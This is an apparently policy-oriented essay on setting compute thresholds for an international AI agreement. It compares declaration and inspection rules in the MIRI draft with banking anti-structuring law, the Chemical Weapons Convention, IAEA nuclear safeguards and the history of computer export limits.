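A rule can also be so broad that it adds together the work of unrelated people. The chips in a cloud data centre should count as one cluster, since the operator could use them all for the same job. But if 2,000 customers there each fine-tune a model with 10^21 FLOP, their total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. A rule that treated the data centre's work as one run would ban all 2,000 harmless projects, though each used only a thousandth of the limit.

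The US definition of linked data centres carries a similar risk. Large cloud companies routinely balance workloads and copy data between sites, so a broad reading could count sites on several continents as one data centre. Morrison Foerster advise operators to check whether this might apply to them, and to consider separating the computing they supply to companies headquartered in China and the other restricted countries.

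Drafters would also have to decide whether such a threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. If 40 unrelated Chinese companies each rented 25 H100s from the same data centre, their combined TPP would be 15,824,000. That is above the US threshold, although each company alone would reach only about 3 per cent of it. An export rule meant to limit a country's total access might reasonably count them together, but a rule meant to find hidden training runs should do so only with evidence that the companies are cooperating. That evidence could be a common controller, shared work on one model, or large exchanges of data between their computing jobs.

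### Intent and effect

US banking law has dealt with deliberate splitting for decades and uses two tests. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must add up the transactions they know a customer has made on the same business day, so two deposits of $6,000 at different branches require a report. This is a test of effect, because the customer's reasons don't matter.

If the customer deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, the daily rule doesn't apply. But under section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, splitting the money this way is an offence if the customer does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement, even if they earned the money legally.

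Even domestic courts have found intent hard to handle. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that splitting transactions was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Tax officials later seized money that small businesses had earned lawfully. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 restricted such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that the owner had split up to hide another crime.

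The MIRI draft also relies partly on intent. Scher and colleagues require that small groups of chips outside monitored facilities "are not rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". Inspectors would therefore have to establish why a company had moved its chips. It could move 12 chips to a new office because its lease had expired, but not move them before each inspection to avoid monitoring.

The draft's ban on splitting up clusters is more ambiguous. States may not disaggregate or reassign chips "to evade this requirement", which is a test of intent. They also may not do so "to cause" a covered cluster to drop out of that category, which could refer to either the purpose or the result. Suppose a university with 24 H100s sells ten to a hospital that needs them for medical imaging. The university keeps 14, so neither group exceeds the threshold of 16. The sale is a violation if the clause refers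 to the result, but legal if it refers to the purpose.

For dangerous training itself, Scher and colleagues' draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's training limits aims to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore need to prove only what the developer did, without having to prove a motive.

A treaty's declaration rules should rely mainly on effect. A prosecutor can seize a bank customer's emails and question the cashier, but an inspectorate has no comparable power over a government. An innocent mistake also does less harm if the only consequence is a declaration. In the hospital example, both groups of chips could stay on the register for two years after the sale, unless an inspector confirmed sooner that the new owner was independent. The university and the hospital would have some paperwork, but the sale could still go ahead.

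Intent would still matter when the parties decided how seriously to treat an omission, and they could sometimes infer it from a pattern. If inspectors found 40 undeclared groups of exactly 16 H100s under the same controller, the omissions would be difficult to explain as clerical errors.

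## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts declarations into tiers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, classifies a poison as a chemical weapon based on what its owner intends to do with it. But a government must list a factory in its yearly declaration based on which chemicals the factory handles and in what quantity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives the declarations and sends inspectors. States have declared ordinary commercial plants under these rules for nearly three decades, which makes the convention a useful model for a compute agreement.

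### Two questions about each chemical

The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical's schedule depends mainly on how dangerous it is as a weapon or as an ingredient of one, and on how much lawful industry uses it.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no lawful use and that either have been developed or used as weapons by states or closely resemble chemicals that have. It includes sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk.

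A chemical's commercial use can outweigh its danger as a weapon in deciding its schedule. Armies killed soldiers with phosgene in the First World War, but plastics manufacturers now use it on a large scale, so it is in Schedule 3, where the rules are lightest. Schedule 1 would have limited each country to one tonne.

States must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. These plants matter because their equipment is versatile, according to UK government guidance (2016). They are the convention's closest equivalent to a general-purpose data centre, since inspectors care about what a plant could make as well as what it makes now.

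### Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection

The Verification Annex, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets one annual quantity for declaring a site and usually a higher one for exposing it to routine inspection:

| Chemicals | Declare | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at a state's main small-scale facility | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, at one other facility for work on protection | Any amount, up to a limit of 10 kg | Any amount |
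| Schedule 1, at other research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | Above 100 g, up to a limit of 10 kg | Above 100 g |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes in total |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
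| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes per site | Above 200 tonnes per site |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to making, processing or consuming a chemical, and the others only to making it. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) writes in *Thresholds* that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten only for Schedule 2. It is under seven for Schedule 3, and for most unlisted chemicals the two thresholds are the same.

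A plant that makes 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient in a year must declare its owner, address, activities and output, but the OPCW can't inspect it routinely. If the plant expects to make 12 tonnes next year, the OPCW can routinely inspect it on the basis of that forecast alone. The plant remains subject to these inspections for three years after its output falls, so the owner can't avoid them by pausing production.

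Inspections also become less intrusive from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Inspectors monitor Schedule 1 facilities systematically, partly with instruments they leave on site. At a Schedule 2 site they can stay for 96 hours after giving 48 hours' notice. At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, they can stay for only 24 hours, must give 120 hours' notice, and can see records only if the state agrees. Each year, a country can receive at most 20 of these lighter inspections, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is lower. In a country with 1,000 such sites, a typical site could therefore expect at most one inspection every 50 years.

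Schedule 3 declarations give output only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, to protect commercial secrets. But each state must report national totals for every chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, including imports and exports, and break the trade down by country. The OPCW can then compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports.

### Mixtures and plant sites

States generally don't have to declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless someone could easily recover enough of the chemical to pose a risk. India's NACWC gives the limit for Schedule 3 chemicals as 30 per cent. A plant that makes 200 tonnes of a mixture containing 25 per cent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, therefore doesn't have to declare the 50 tonnes of triethanolamine in it.

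A similar exemption for data centres would be a mistake, because an operator can switch a few AI chips in a large ordinary data centre to a new job with a command, whereas separating a chemical from a mixture takes work. A compute agreement should count all of those chips, even if they are a small share of the data centre's hardware.

The convention adds up production across a site for unlisted organic chemicals, but it appears not to for Schedule 3 chemicals. The 200-tonne threshold for unlisted organic chemicals applies to the site's total, so fifty plants on one site making 5 tonnes each would exceed it. For Schedule 3, a site qualifies if it contains "one or more plants" that made more than 30 tonnes, which reads most naturally as a test of each plant. Under that reading, two neighbouring plants making 25 tonnes of phosgene each would have nothing to declare.

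Each of these thresholds applies to a single site, so a weapons maker could stay below them by splitting production across several sites. It would still have to ship the chemicals somewhere to combine them, and investigators could look for the shipments. Chips at distant sites can work together without shipping anything, so a compute agreement needs rules for linked sites and common control, which the convention lacks.

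### The ban that needs no list

The schedules determine what industry must declare, but under the annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or ingredient, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

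A state that invents a new poison and stockpiles it for war violates the convention, even if the poison is on no schedule. It must also declare the stockpile, because Article III requires states to declare all their chemical weapons. But routine inspections would not cover a plant making the poison in small amounts, because its output would fall below the thresholds for unlisted chemicals.

The reference to quantities helps to prove intent. A laboratory with a few grams of a nerve agent may be testing gas masks, but that work would not require several tonnes.

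### How Novichok agents reached the list

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In June the same chemical killed a person in nearby Amesbury. The agent was not on any of the convention's schedules. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, as Arms Control Today pointed out, but only listing it would make it subject to routine declaration and inspection.

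On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1(A). According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the organisation's Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, but a state objected within the 90 days allowed.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a paper by a former OPCW official for a UN research institute, identifies that state as Russia. Russia had proposed five groups of chemicals of its own. The Council rejected that proposal, largely because one group didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Burundi objected to the rejection. The two objections sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the parties. Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals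 by consensus. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, the first change to the schedules in 23 years.

The change took effect 27 months after the attack and 600 days after the first proposal. The convention gives the Council 90 days to make a recommendation and states 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days later. An uncontested proposal could have taken effect in about 360 days, so the objections added roughly eight months.

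But most of the lag came before anyone proposed a change. Britain dated the undeclared Soviet programme to the 1970s. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 and found no information they could verify, and the published chemical structures contradicted one another. A faster amendment procedure would not have shortened that part of the delay.

The parties also had to choose whether to list single chemicals or families of chemicals. Kelle calculates that the two families in the joint proposal cover about 300 billion possible structures, even on a restrictive count. Critics noted that some of these might not be very toxic. Russia's versions of the same two families covered only seven structures. Another Russian entry, which the parties adopted, names a single molecule.

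In August 2020, within three months of the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted Novichok. It combined features of one of the newly listed families with features of that single molecule. Listing a family instead of the single molecule might have covered it, though Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

A 27-month delay would be long for AI. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the computation needed for a given capability falls about twelvefold in that time. A compute agreement modelled on the convention would need a way to change its thresholds before an incident forced the parties to act. It would also need its own general purpose criterion, so that a dangerous project remained illegal even if it used less computation than the thresholds specified.

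### A trial scheme for AI

The following scheme applies the convention's pattern to computing, using illustrative numbers throughout. It assumes the parties are mainly worried about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and want to inspect any cluster that could complete one within a year.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 8,000 of them a year. The inspection threshold for linked AI chips is therefore 8,000 H100s. The declaration threshold is one-tenth of that, or 800, which is the same ratio as in Schedule 2.

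| Tier | What it covers | Declare | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clusters that carried out a run above 10^26 FLOP in the past three years, or will in the next year | Every cluster | Every cluster |
| 2 | Other AI chips joined by a fast network | Above 800 H100-equivalents | Above 8,000 |
| 3 | AI chips on one site without a fast network, and gaming cards in racks | Above 3,000 H100-equivalents | Above 20,000 |

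The Tier 3 thresholds have the same ratio as the Schedule 3 thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes. As with chemicals, each state would also report how many chips of each model it made, imported and exported, with no minimum quantity.

Suppose a cloud company runs a linked cluster of 5,000 H100s. Its government would declare the cluster's location, owner, chip models and main uses, but inspectors would not visit routinely. If the company planned to expand the cluster to 9,000 H100s next year, it would become open to inspection before the new chips arrived. A university with 500 H100s would have nothing to declare, though its chips would still count in the national totals.

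Those totals would help reveal omissions. If a state had 20,000 H100s and its declared sites held 14,000, the other 6,000 would have to be at sites too small to declare, or the declaration would be incomplete. Keeping 6,000 chips at such small sites would take at least two sites if the chips at each weren't linked by a fast network, or at least eight if they were.

The main advantage of two thresholds is that governments may accept a long list of declared sites more readily if foreign inspectors won't visit most of them. The drawback is that a state can keep a cluster at 7,900 H100-equivalents and know that nobody will routinely check what it does. The parties could reduce that risk by letting inspectors visit a few randomly chosen sites between the two thresholds each year, though the convention doesn't allow such visits for Schedule 2.

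A stricter agreement would have less room for a gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds. If the parties were worried about runs above 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft agreement, the same calculation would put the inspection threshold at 80 H100s and the declaration threshold at eight, the number in a single server.

### Where the likeness fails

Sarin is as poisonous today as it was in 1997, so a quantity threshold that made sense then still does. But a cluster of 800 H100s becomes more significant as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, in two years the cluster could do what takes 7,200 H100s now, almost enough to have met the inspection threshold when the parties signed.

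A chip's importance also depends on what it is connected to. A chemical moves to another schedule only when the parties agree to move it, but an owner could turn 15,000 separate chips in Tier 3 into an inspectable Tier 2 cluster by installing a fast network. Under the convention, if a plant plans new work with a Schedule 2 chemical after sending in its annual forecast, its government must declare the work at least five days before it starts. A compute agreement could require owners to give similar notice before connecting chips, but earlier, so that inspectors have more time to respond.

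Chemical thresholds also apply to the amount a plant handles in a year, whereas a cluster threshold applies to equipment, which can keep running for longer than that. The cloud company's 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A patient violator could therefore stay below the inspection threshold and still complete the run.

The convention's question about lawful use is harder to apply to AI compute. The most dangerous chemicals have almost no civilian market, so states could accept severe limits on them. But the largest AI clusters are both the most dangerous and among the most valuable commercially. If they were sorted like phosgene, which has large commercial uses, they would get the lightest inspections. The trial scheme therefore puts them in Tier 1 regardless of their lawful uses.

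For the same reason, the quantity of chips is weaker evidence of intent than the quantity of a chemical. Several tonnes of nerve agent have no innocent explanation, but 8,000 H100s might be running a popular chatbot. At a chemical plant, inspectors can also take samples and test for listed chemicals that the owner didn't declare, and sometimes for the stable products left when those chemicals break down. A chip retains no such residue of a finished training run, so inspectors would depend on records made during the run.

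## How nuclear safeguards combine full inventories with equipment lists

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles small enough amounts has nothing to declare. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, require a state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to account for all its nuclear material, apart from small exempted amounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts. Separate lists cover equipment, such as reactor vessels and centrifuges, that a state could use to produce more material. A compute agreement could borrow both methods by requiring states to account for their chips and by listing the machines and parts that chipmakers need.

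### What goes into the account

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the standard text for safeguards agreements. It leaves uranium in mines and ore-processing plants outside safeguards. Full safeguards begin when uranium leaves a plant in a form pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction.) Before that point, a state only has to report certain imports and exports to the IAEA. After it, the state must report every change in its stock until the material leaves the country or the IAEA agrees that it is used up or practically irrecoverable.

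Inspectors then need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, but for the most dangerous materials the limits are well below a significant quantity. Exemptions across the whole country can cover at most 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium counts towards that limit according to its enrichment, so either 125 kg at 4 per cent or 1.1 kg at 90 per cent would use it up. If the owner stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply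 to it again.

Because the allowance is national, a state gains nothing by dividing its exempt material among many sites. The MIRI draft agreement has no national limit, so a country could have 1,000 separate groups of 16 H100s, and none of the 16,000 chips would appear in its register. A national allowance would close that gap. The trial scheme in the previous section treated 8,000 chips as the number that mattered. If drafters kept the nuclear ratio for plutonium, one-eighth, each country could exempt at most 1,000 H100-equivalents in total. Its government would have to know roughly who owned those chips, but inspectors would not have to monitor them.

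Countries with almost no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. Under the original version, published in 1974, they did not have to submit an initial report or admit inspectors, so the IAEA had little means of checking how much material they had. The IAEA's governing board recognised this as a weakness in 2005, and the revised version requires an initial report and allows inspections. States that have decided to build a nuclear facility can't use it. Similar terms would suit the many parties to a compute agreement that would have few AI chips. They would have light duties, including an initial count that inspectors could check, and would take on full duties from the day their government approved a large data centre.

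### Why the books rarely balance

INFCIRC/153 divides nuclear plants into areas where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the operator starts with the last measured stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and losses, and gets the book inventory. Then the operator measures what is actually there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Here is an invented year at a plant that handles plutonium:

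| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured stock, 1 January | 200.0 |
| Received | + 800.0 |
| Shipped | − 790.0 |
| Measured waste | − 4.0 |
| Book inventory, 31 December | 206.0 |
| Measured stock, 31 December | 203.5 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2.5 |

The missing 2.5 kg may never have existed. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement is slightly wrong. If the typical error is 0.3 per cent, the operator could be out by 0.6 kg on each stock figure and 2.4 kg on both receipts and shipments. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in the whole balance is

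√(0.6² + 2.4² + 2.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 3.5 kg.

A MUF of 2.5 kg is therefore unremarkable, and in another year the plant might appear to have gained plutonium. But if the plant handled ten times as much plutonium, the typical error would be 35 kg, more than four significant quantities. A state could then remove 8 kg over a year without producing a suspicious MUF. The IAEA calls this method of concealment "diversion into MUF".

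For this reason, inspectors also use seals and cameras. If a seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. A seal can show that someone has opened the container, but it can't stop them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI hardware also needs to show evidence of tampering, because no device will be tamper-proof.

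### Lists of equipment

The NPT also restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium and enriched uranium. A supplier may sell it to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply to the material involved. The treaty doesn't define the phrase, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to work out what it covered, according to a United Nations conference paper. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Its list is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

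The committee's 39 governments now include the United States, China and Russia. Their latest list, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), shows how they apply the phrase. They added equipment for three more ways of making heavy water, which some reactors use. They also removed infrared analysers because the ones in heavy-water plants, though useful, are not especially designed for that work.

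The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another association of exporting states, publishes its trigger list in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2007) and later revisions. It keeps a separate list of dual-use goods, which have civilian uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to fuel production outside safeguards.

Such lists take effect through national law, which can leave old versions in force. The South African Government, for instance, copied the full March 2000 edition of the dual-use list into its regulations, so a later edition would not apply there until officials changed the regulations.

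### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which legally covered all of the country's nuclear material, whether or not the government had declared it. But the IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared. In a 1989 paper, the IAEA had described its inspection goals as mainly confirming that a facility's records were correct and carrying out certain inspections on time.

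INFCIRC/153 also limits routine inspections to agreed points within declared facilities and to their records. Inspectors can ask for a special inspection elsewhere but must consult the state first. They could have found that the accounts balanced at every declared plant and still missed material that had never been recorded.

The IAEA's board made one change quickly. States used to provide design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new facility. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build. Other changes needed new legal powers, which the board set out in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). A state that accepts this Additional Protocol must also declare:

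- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map;
- government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material;
- the location and capacity of uranium mines;
- the scale of 15 activities, mostly the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges and reactor control rods;
- exports of listed equipment, every quarter;
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

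Inspectors don't check all of this systematically. They can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can also take environmental samples at other locations to look for the traces that nuclear work leaves in dust and soil.

For compute, the list of buildings may be the most useful item. A state could declare a data centre accurately and put undeclared chips in the warehouse next door. If the declaration had to describe the warehouse too, inspectors could compare that description with the warehouse's power supply and cooling equipment. The rule on design information would also help, since a data centre takes longer to build than to fill with chips. Environmental and chemical sampling have no obvious equivalents for chips.

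### Chips as counted items

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium powder because they can be counted rather than weighed. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships 1,000 and destroys 200 under supervision. Its books should show 43,800. If inspectors count 43,790, weighing error can't explain the difference, and they can use serial numbers to identify the ten missing chips.

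A cheating state would have to interfere with the items themselves. The IAEA warns that a state could replace missing fuel with dummies, or borrow fuel from another facility while inspectors are present. A data centre operator could similarly replace working chips with broken ones, or bring in chips from another site the night before a count. Inspectors could respond by testing the speed of a random sample of chips and counting the chips at several sites on the same day.

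The count also has to be precise enough for the agreement's purpose. In the plutonium example, a significant quantity is 1/125 of what the plant handled. For a country with 500,000 H100s, the 8,000 chips in the trial scheme are about 1/63 of the total, so ordinary commercial records would probably be good enough. The 16 chips in the MIRI draft are 1/31,250 of the total. If clerks mistyped one serial number in 10,000, the country would have 50 mismatches, about three times the draft's 16 chips. Inspectors would have to resolve nearly every clerical error before they could draw a conclusion.

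The comparison with plutonium is closer inside the factory. Chipmakers print many processors on each silicon wafer, and some don't work. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 such wafers, and 80 per cent of the 600,000 processors work. If it reports that only 78 per cent work, it has written off 12,000 working processors as scrap. No one outside the factory would have seen a serial number for any of them.

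An account that began when a finished chip received its serial number would therefore exclude the missing 12,000. Article VI of the MIRI draft starts monitoring at fabrication and continues through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Scher and colleagues also ban the resale of parts without permission, and count broken or defective chips as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. An annex should apply the same counting rule to rejected processors and partly finished wafers.

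High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides a second check. If each processor needs five memory stacks, the 12,000 hidden processors would need 60,000 stacks. Inspectors who tracked both parts could notice that memory makers had shipped more stacks than the declared processors could contain. This wouldn't work for processors with built-in memory.

### A trigger list for chip-making

Counting chips as they leave known factories doesn't reveal a secret factory, so an agreement would also have to cover chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few suppliers. By their account, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Factories also need packaging equipment, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

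Few of these items would meet the nuclear standard of "especially designed or prepared". HBM comes closest, since AI chips are its main use. But lithography machines also make processors for phones and laptops, and packaging lines can serve other high-end chips. A lithography machine would belong on a dual-use list, for the same reason that infrared analysers were removed from the Zangger list. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by defining chip-making equipment as anything "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips". This definition includes the important machines, but leaves unclear whether a machine counts while its owner is making only phone processors. An annex could settle this by naming machine types and requiring owners to declare them whatever they produce.

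Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval, because a chip typically lasts only a few years. A factory can keep producing for much longer, and a state might join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. Transfers of equipment therefore need the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. China could block the sale of a Dutch machine to an American factory, and the United States could block a Chinese company's purchase. Neither government is likely to accept this readily.

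A nuclear-style trigger would be easier to negotiate than a veto. It would allow a sale if the receiving factory accepted monitoring of everything it made. But it would protect less against a state that later left the agreement, because that state would keep the machine. The parties could reserve the veto for the few machines that are hardest to replace and use the trigger for the rest.

Neither rule covers equipment that a country makes for itself and never exports. Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips. The Additional Protocol addresses the equivalent nuclear problem by requiring states to declare domestic manufacture of centrifuge parts and other equipment. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of chip factories, but Article VI has no register of chipmaking machines like the one for chip clusters. Drafters should add a list of installed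 lithography and packaging equipment, and a yearly statement of how many such machines each state's companies make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that chipmaking will become less concentrated, so the task will get harder with delay.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Stolen plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while chips fail and newer models outperform them. An error in the first chip inventory would therefore matter less over time, although the MIRI draft's limits on chip research would keep old chips competitive for longer. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit annual production to roughly the number needed to replace ageing chips. A state could then overreport chip failures, receive replacements and keep using the old chips. The council could prevent this by allowing one replacement for each destruction certificate.

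The existing stock is a bigger problem. Companies had sold millions of AI chips before any state had to account for them, and some owners have since resold, exported or scrapped theirs. A nuclear balance compares two measured stocks, but a compute agreement would begin without a measured opening stock. If manufacturers had sold more chips in a country than its first register listed, the rest could be abroad, in a scrapyard or in a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once states have registered their clusters, and ask for only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. That seems optimistic for a threshold as low as 16. If a state hid chips before the first count, they would never be recorded, and later balances could show no discrepancy.

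Nuclear safeguards also place lighter obligations on the states whose participation would matter most in a compute agreement. NPT members without nuclear weapons must provide full accounts, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. A compute agreement would require the United States and China to provide a kind of national inventory that neither has had to give the IAEA.

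INFCIRC/153 lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military purpose, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details of the activity. A compute agreement could similarly let armed forces withhold the location and use of their chips if they declared how many of each model they had. Inspectors could then subtract those chips from the national total, though they would have to take the military's figure largely on trust.

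## What happened to performance limits on exported computers

The items on the chemical and nuclear lists change slowly in how dangerous they are, but computers get faster every year. Since the early 1990s, governments have repeatedly set performance limits in their export lists and then had to raise them. These limits are the only thresholds shared by states that measure computing, so their history is the closest precedent for a compute agreement.

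### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to decide which goods could go to the Soviet bloc, and the committee could block a member's export. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 participating states include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China.

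*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), describes the arrangement as voluntary. Each state grants or refuses licences under its own law, and the others can't overturn its decisions. A state may even sell something that another state has just refused to sell to the same buyer. The lists bind exporters only after a government copies them into national law. Changing a list takes consensus, so any of the 42 states can block an update.

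Category 4 of the dual-use list covers computers. It includes any "digital computer" rated above a set speed, and electronic assemblies designed to be combined into a computer above that speed. A computer inside another product, such as a medical scanner, has the same status as the product if the product can't work without it and it isn't the product's principal element.

### Two ways to rate a computer

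Until 2006, officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They first multiplied each processor's speed by a factor for the length of the numbers it handled:

factor = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96).

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Officials then added up the processors, counting the fastest in full and any others that shared its memory at 75 per cent. Four processors that shared memory and were rated at 1,000 MTOPS each came to 1,000 + (3 × 750) = 3,250 MTOPS. Processors with separate memories could count for less, depending on their number and the speed of their connections.

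The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the United States wanted to replace this measure. The measure was hard to calculate, and it gave cheap, widely sold machines the same rating as specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were more useful for military work. It also counted the operations on short numbers that ordinary processors had gained for multimedia, which could overstate a machine's scientific speed by up to a factor of two.

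In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to use adjusted peak performance (APP) instead:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ).

A computer's Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is the sum of its processors' weighted speeds, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A processor's speed is its peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second, and its weight is 0.9 if it is a vector processor and 0.3 otherwise. The first limit was 0.75 WT. A computer with 300 non-vector processors, each performing 8 billion operations per second, has an APP of 300 × 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.72 WT, just under that limit. With vector processors of the same speed, its APP would be 2.16 WT, almost three times the limit.

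APP is a poor measure of AI hardware because a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has a rate of zero under the formula. A data centre full of chips built only for 8-bit and 16-bit operations would therefore have an APP of zero. An H100 has an APP of about 20 WT because it can also perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Officials dropped operations on shorter numbers from the measure in 2006 because counting them made ordinary computers look too powerful. AI developers now rely on those operations, and the US chip rules have counted them again since 2022.

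### How the limits rose

The MTOPS figures below are US licensing limits. From 1996 on, they are the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers in those countries had lower limits until 2000.

| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | US exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | US exports |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | US exports to the China and Russia group |
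| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Same |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar list |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | Wassenaar list |

The dates from 1999 onward are when the US government announced a change, which sometimes took effect months later. The last two are instead the dates of Wassenaar meetings.

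The United States raised its limit seven times in ten years. The limit grew 974-fold, doubling roughly every year. The pace depends partly on which limit is used, because a separate US national-security level stayed at 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then rose directly to 2,000.

The Wassenaar limit grew 93-fold in 16 years, doubling about every two and a half years. States raised it in several steps, including increases in December 2009 and December 2015. Hong Kong first amended its entry in 2006 and did so again in 2010, 2013, 2015, 2021 and 2023, according to the list published by its Trade and Industry Department, which has the 70 WT limit.

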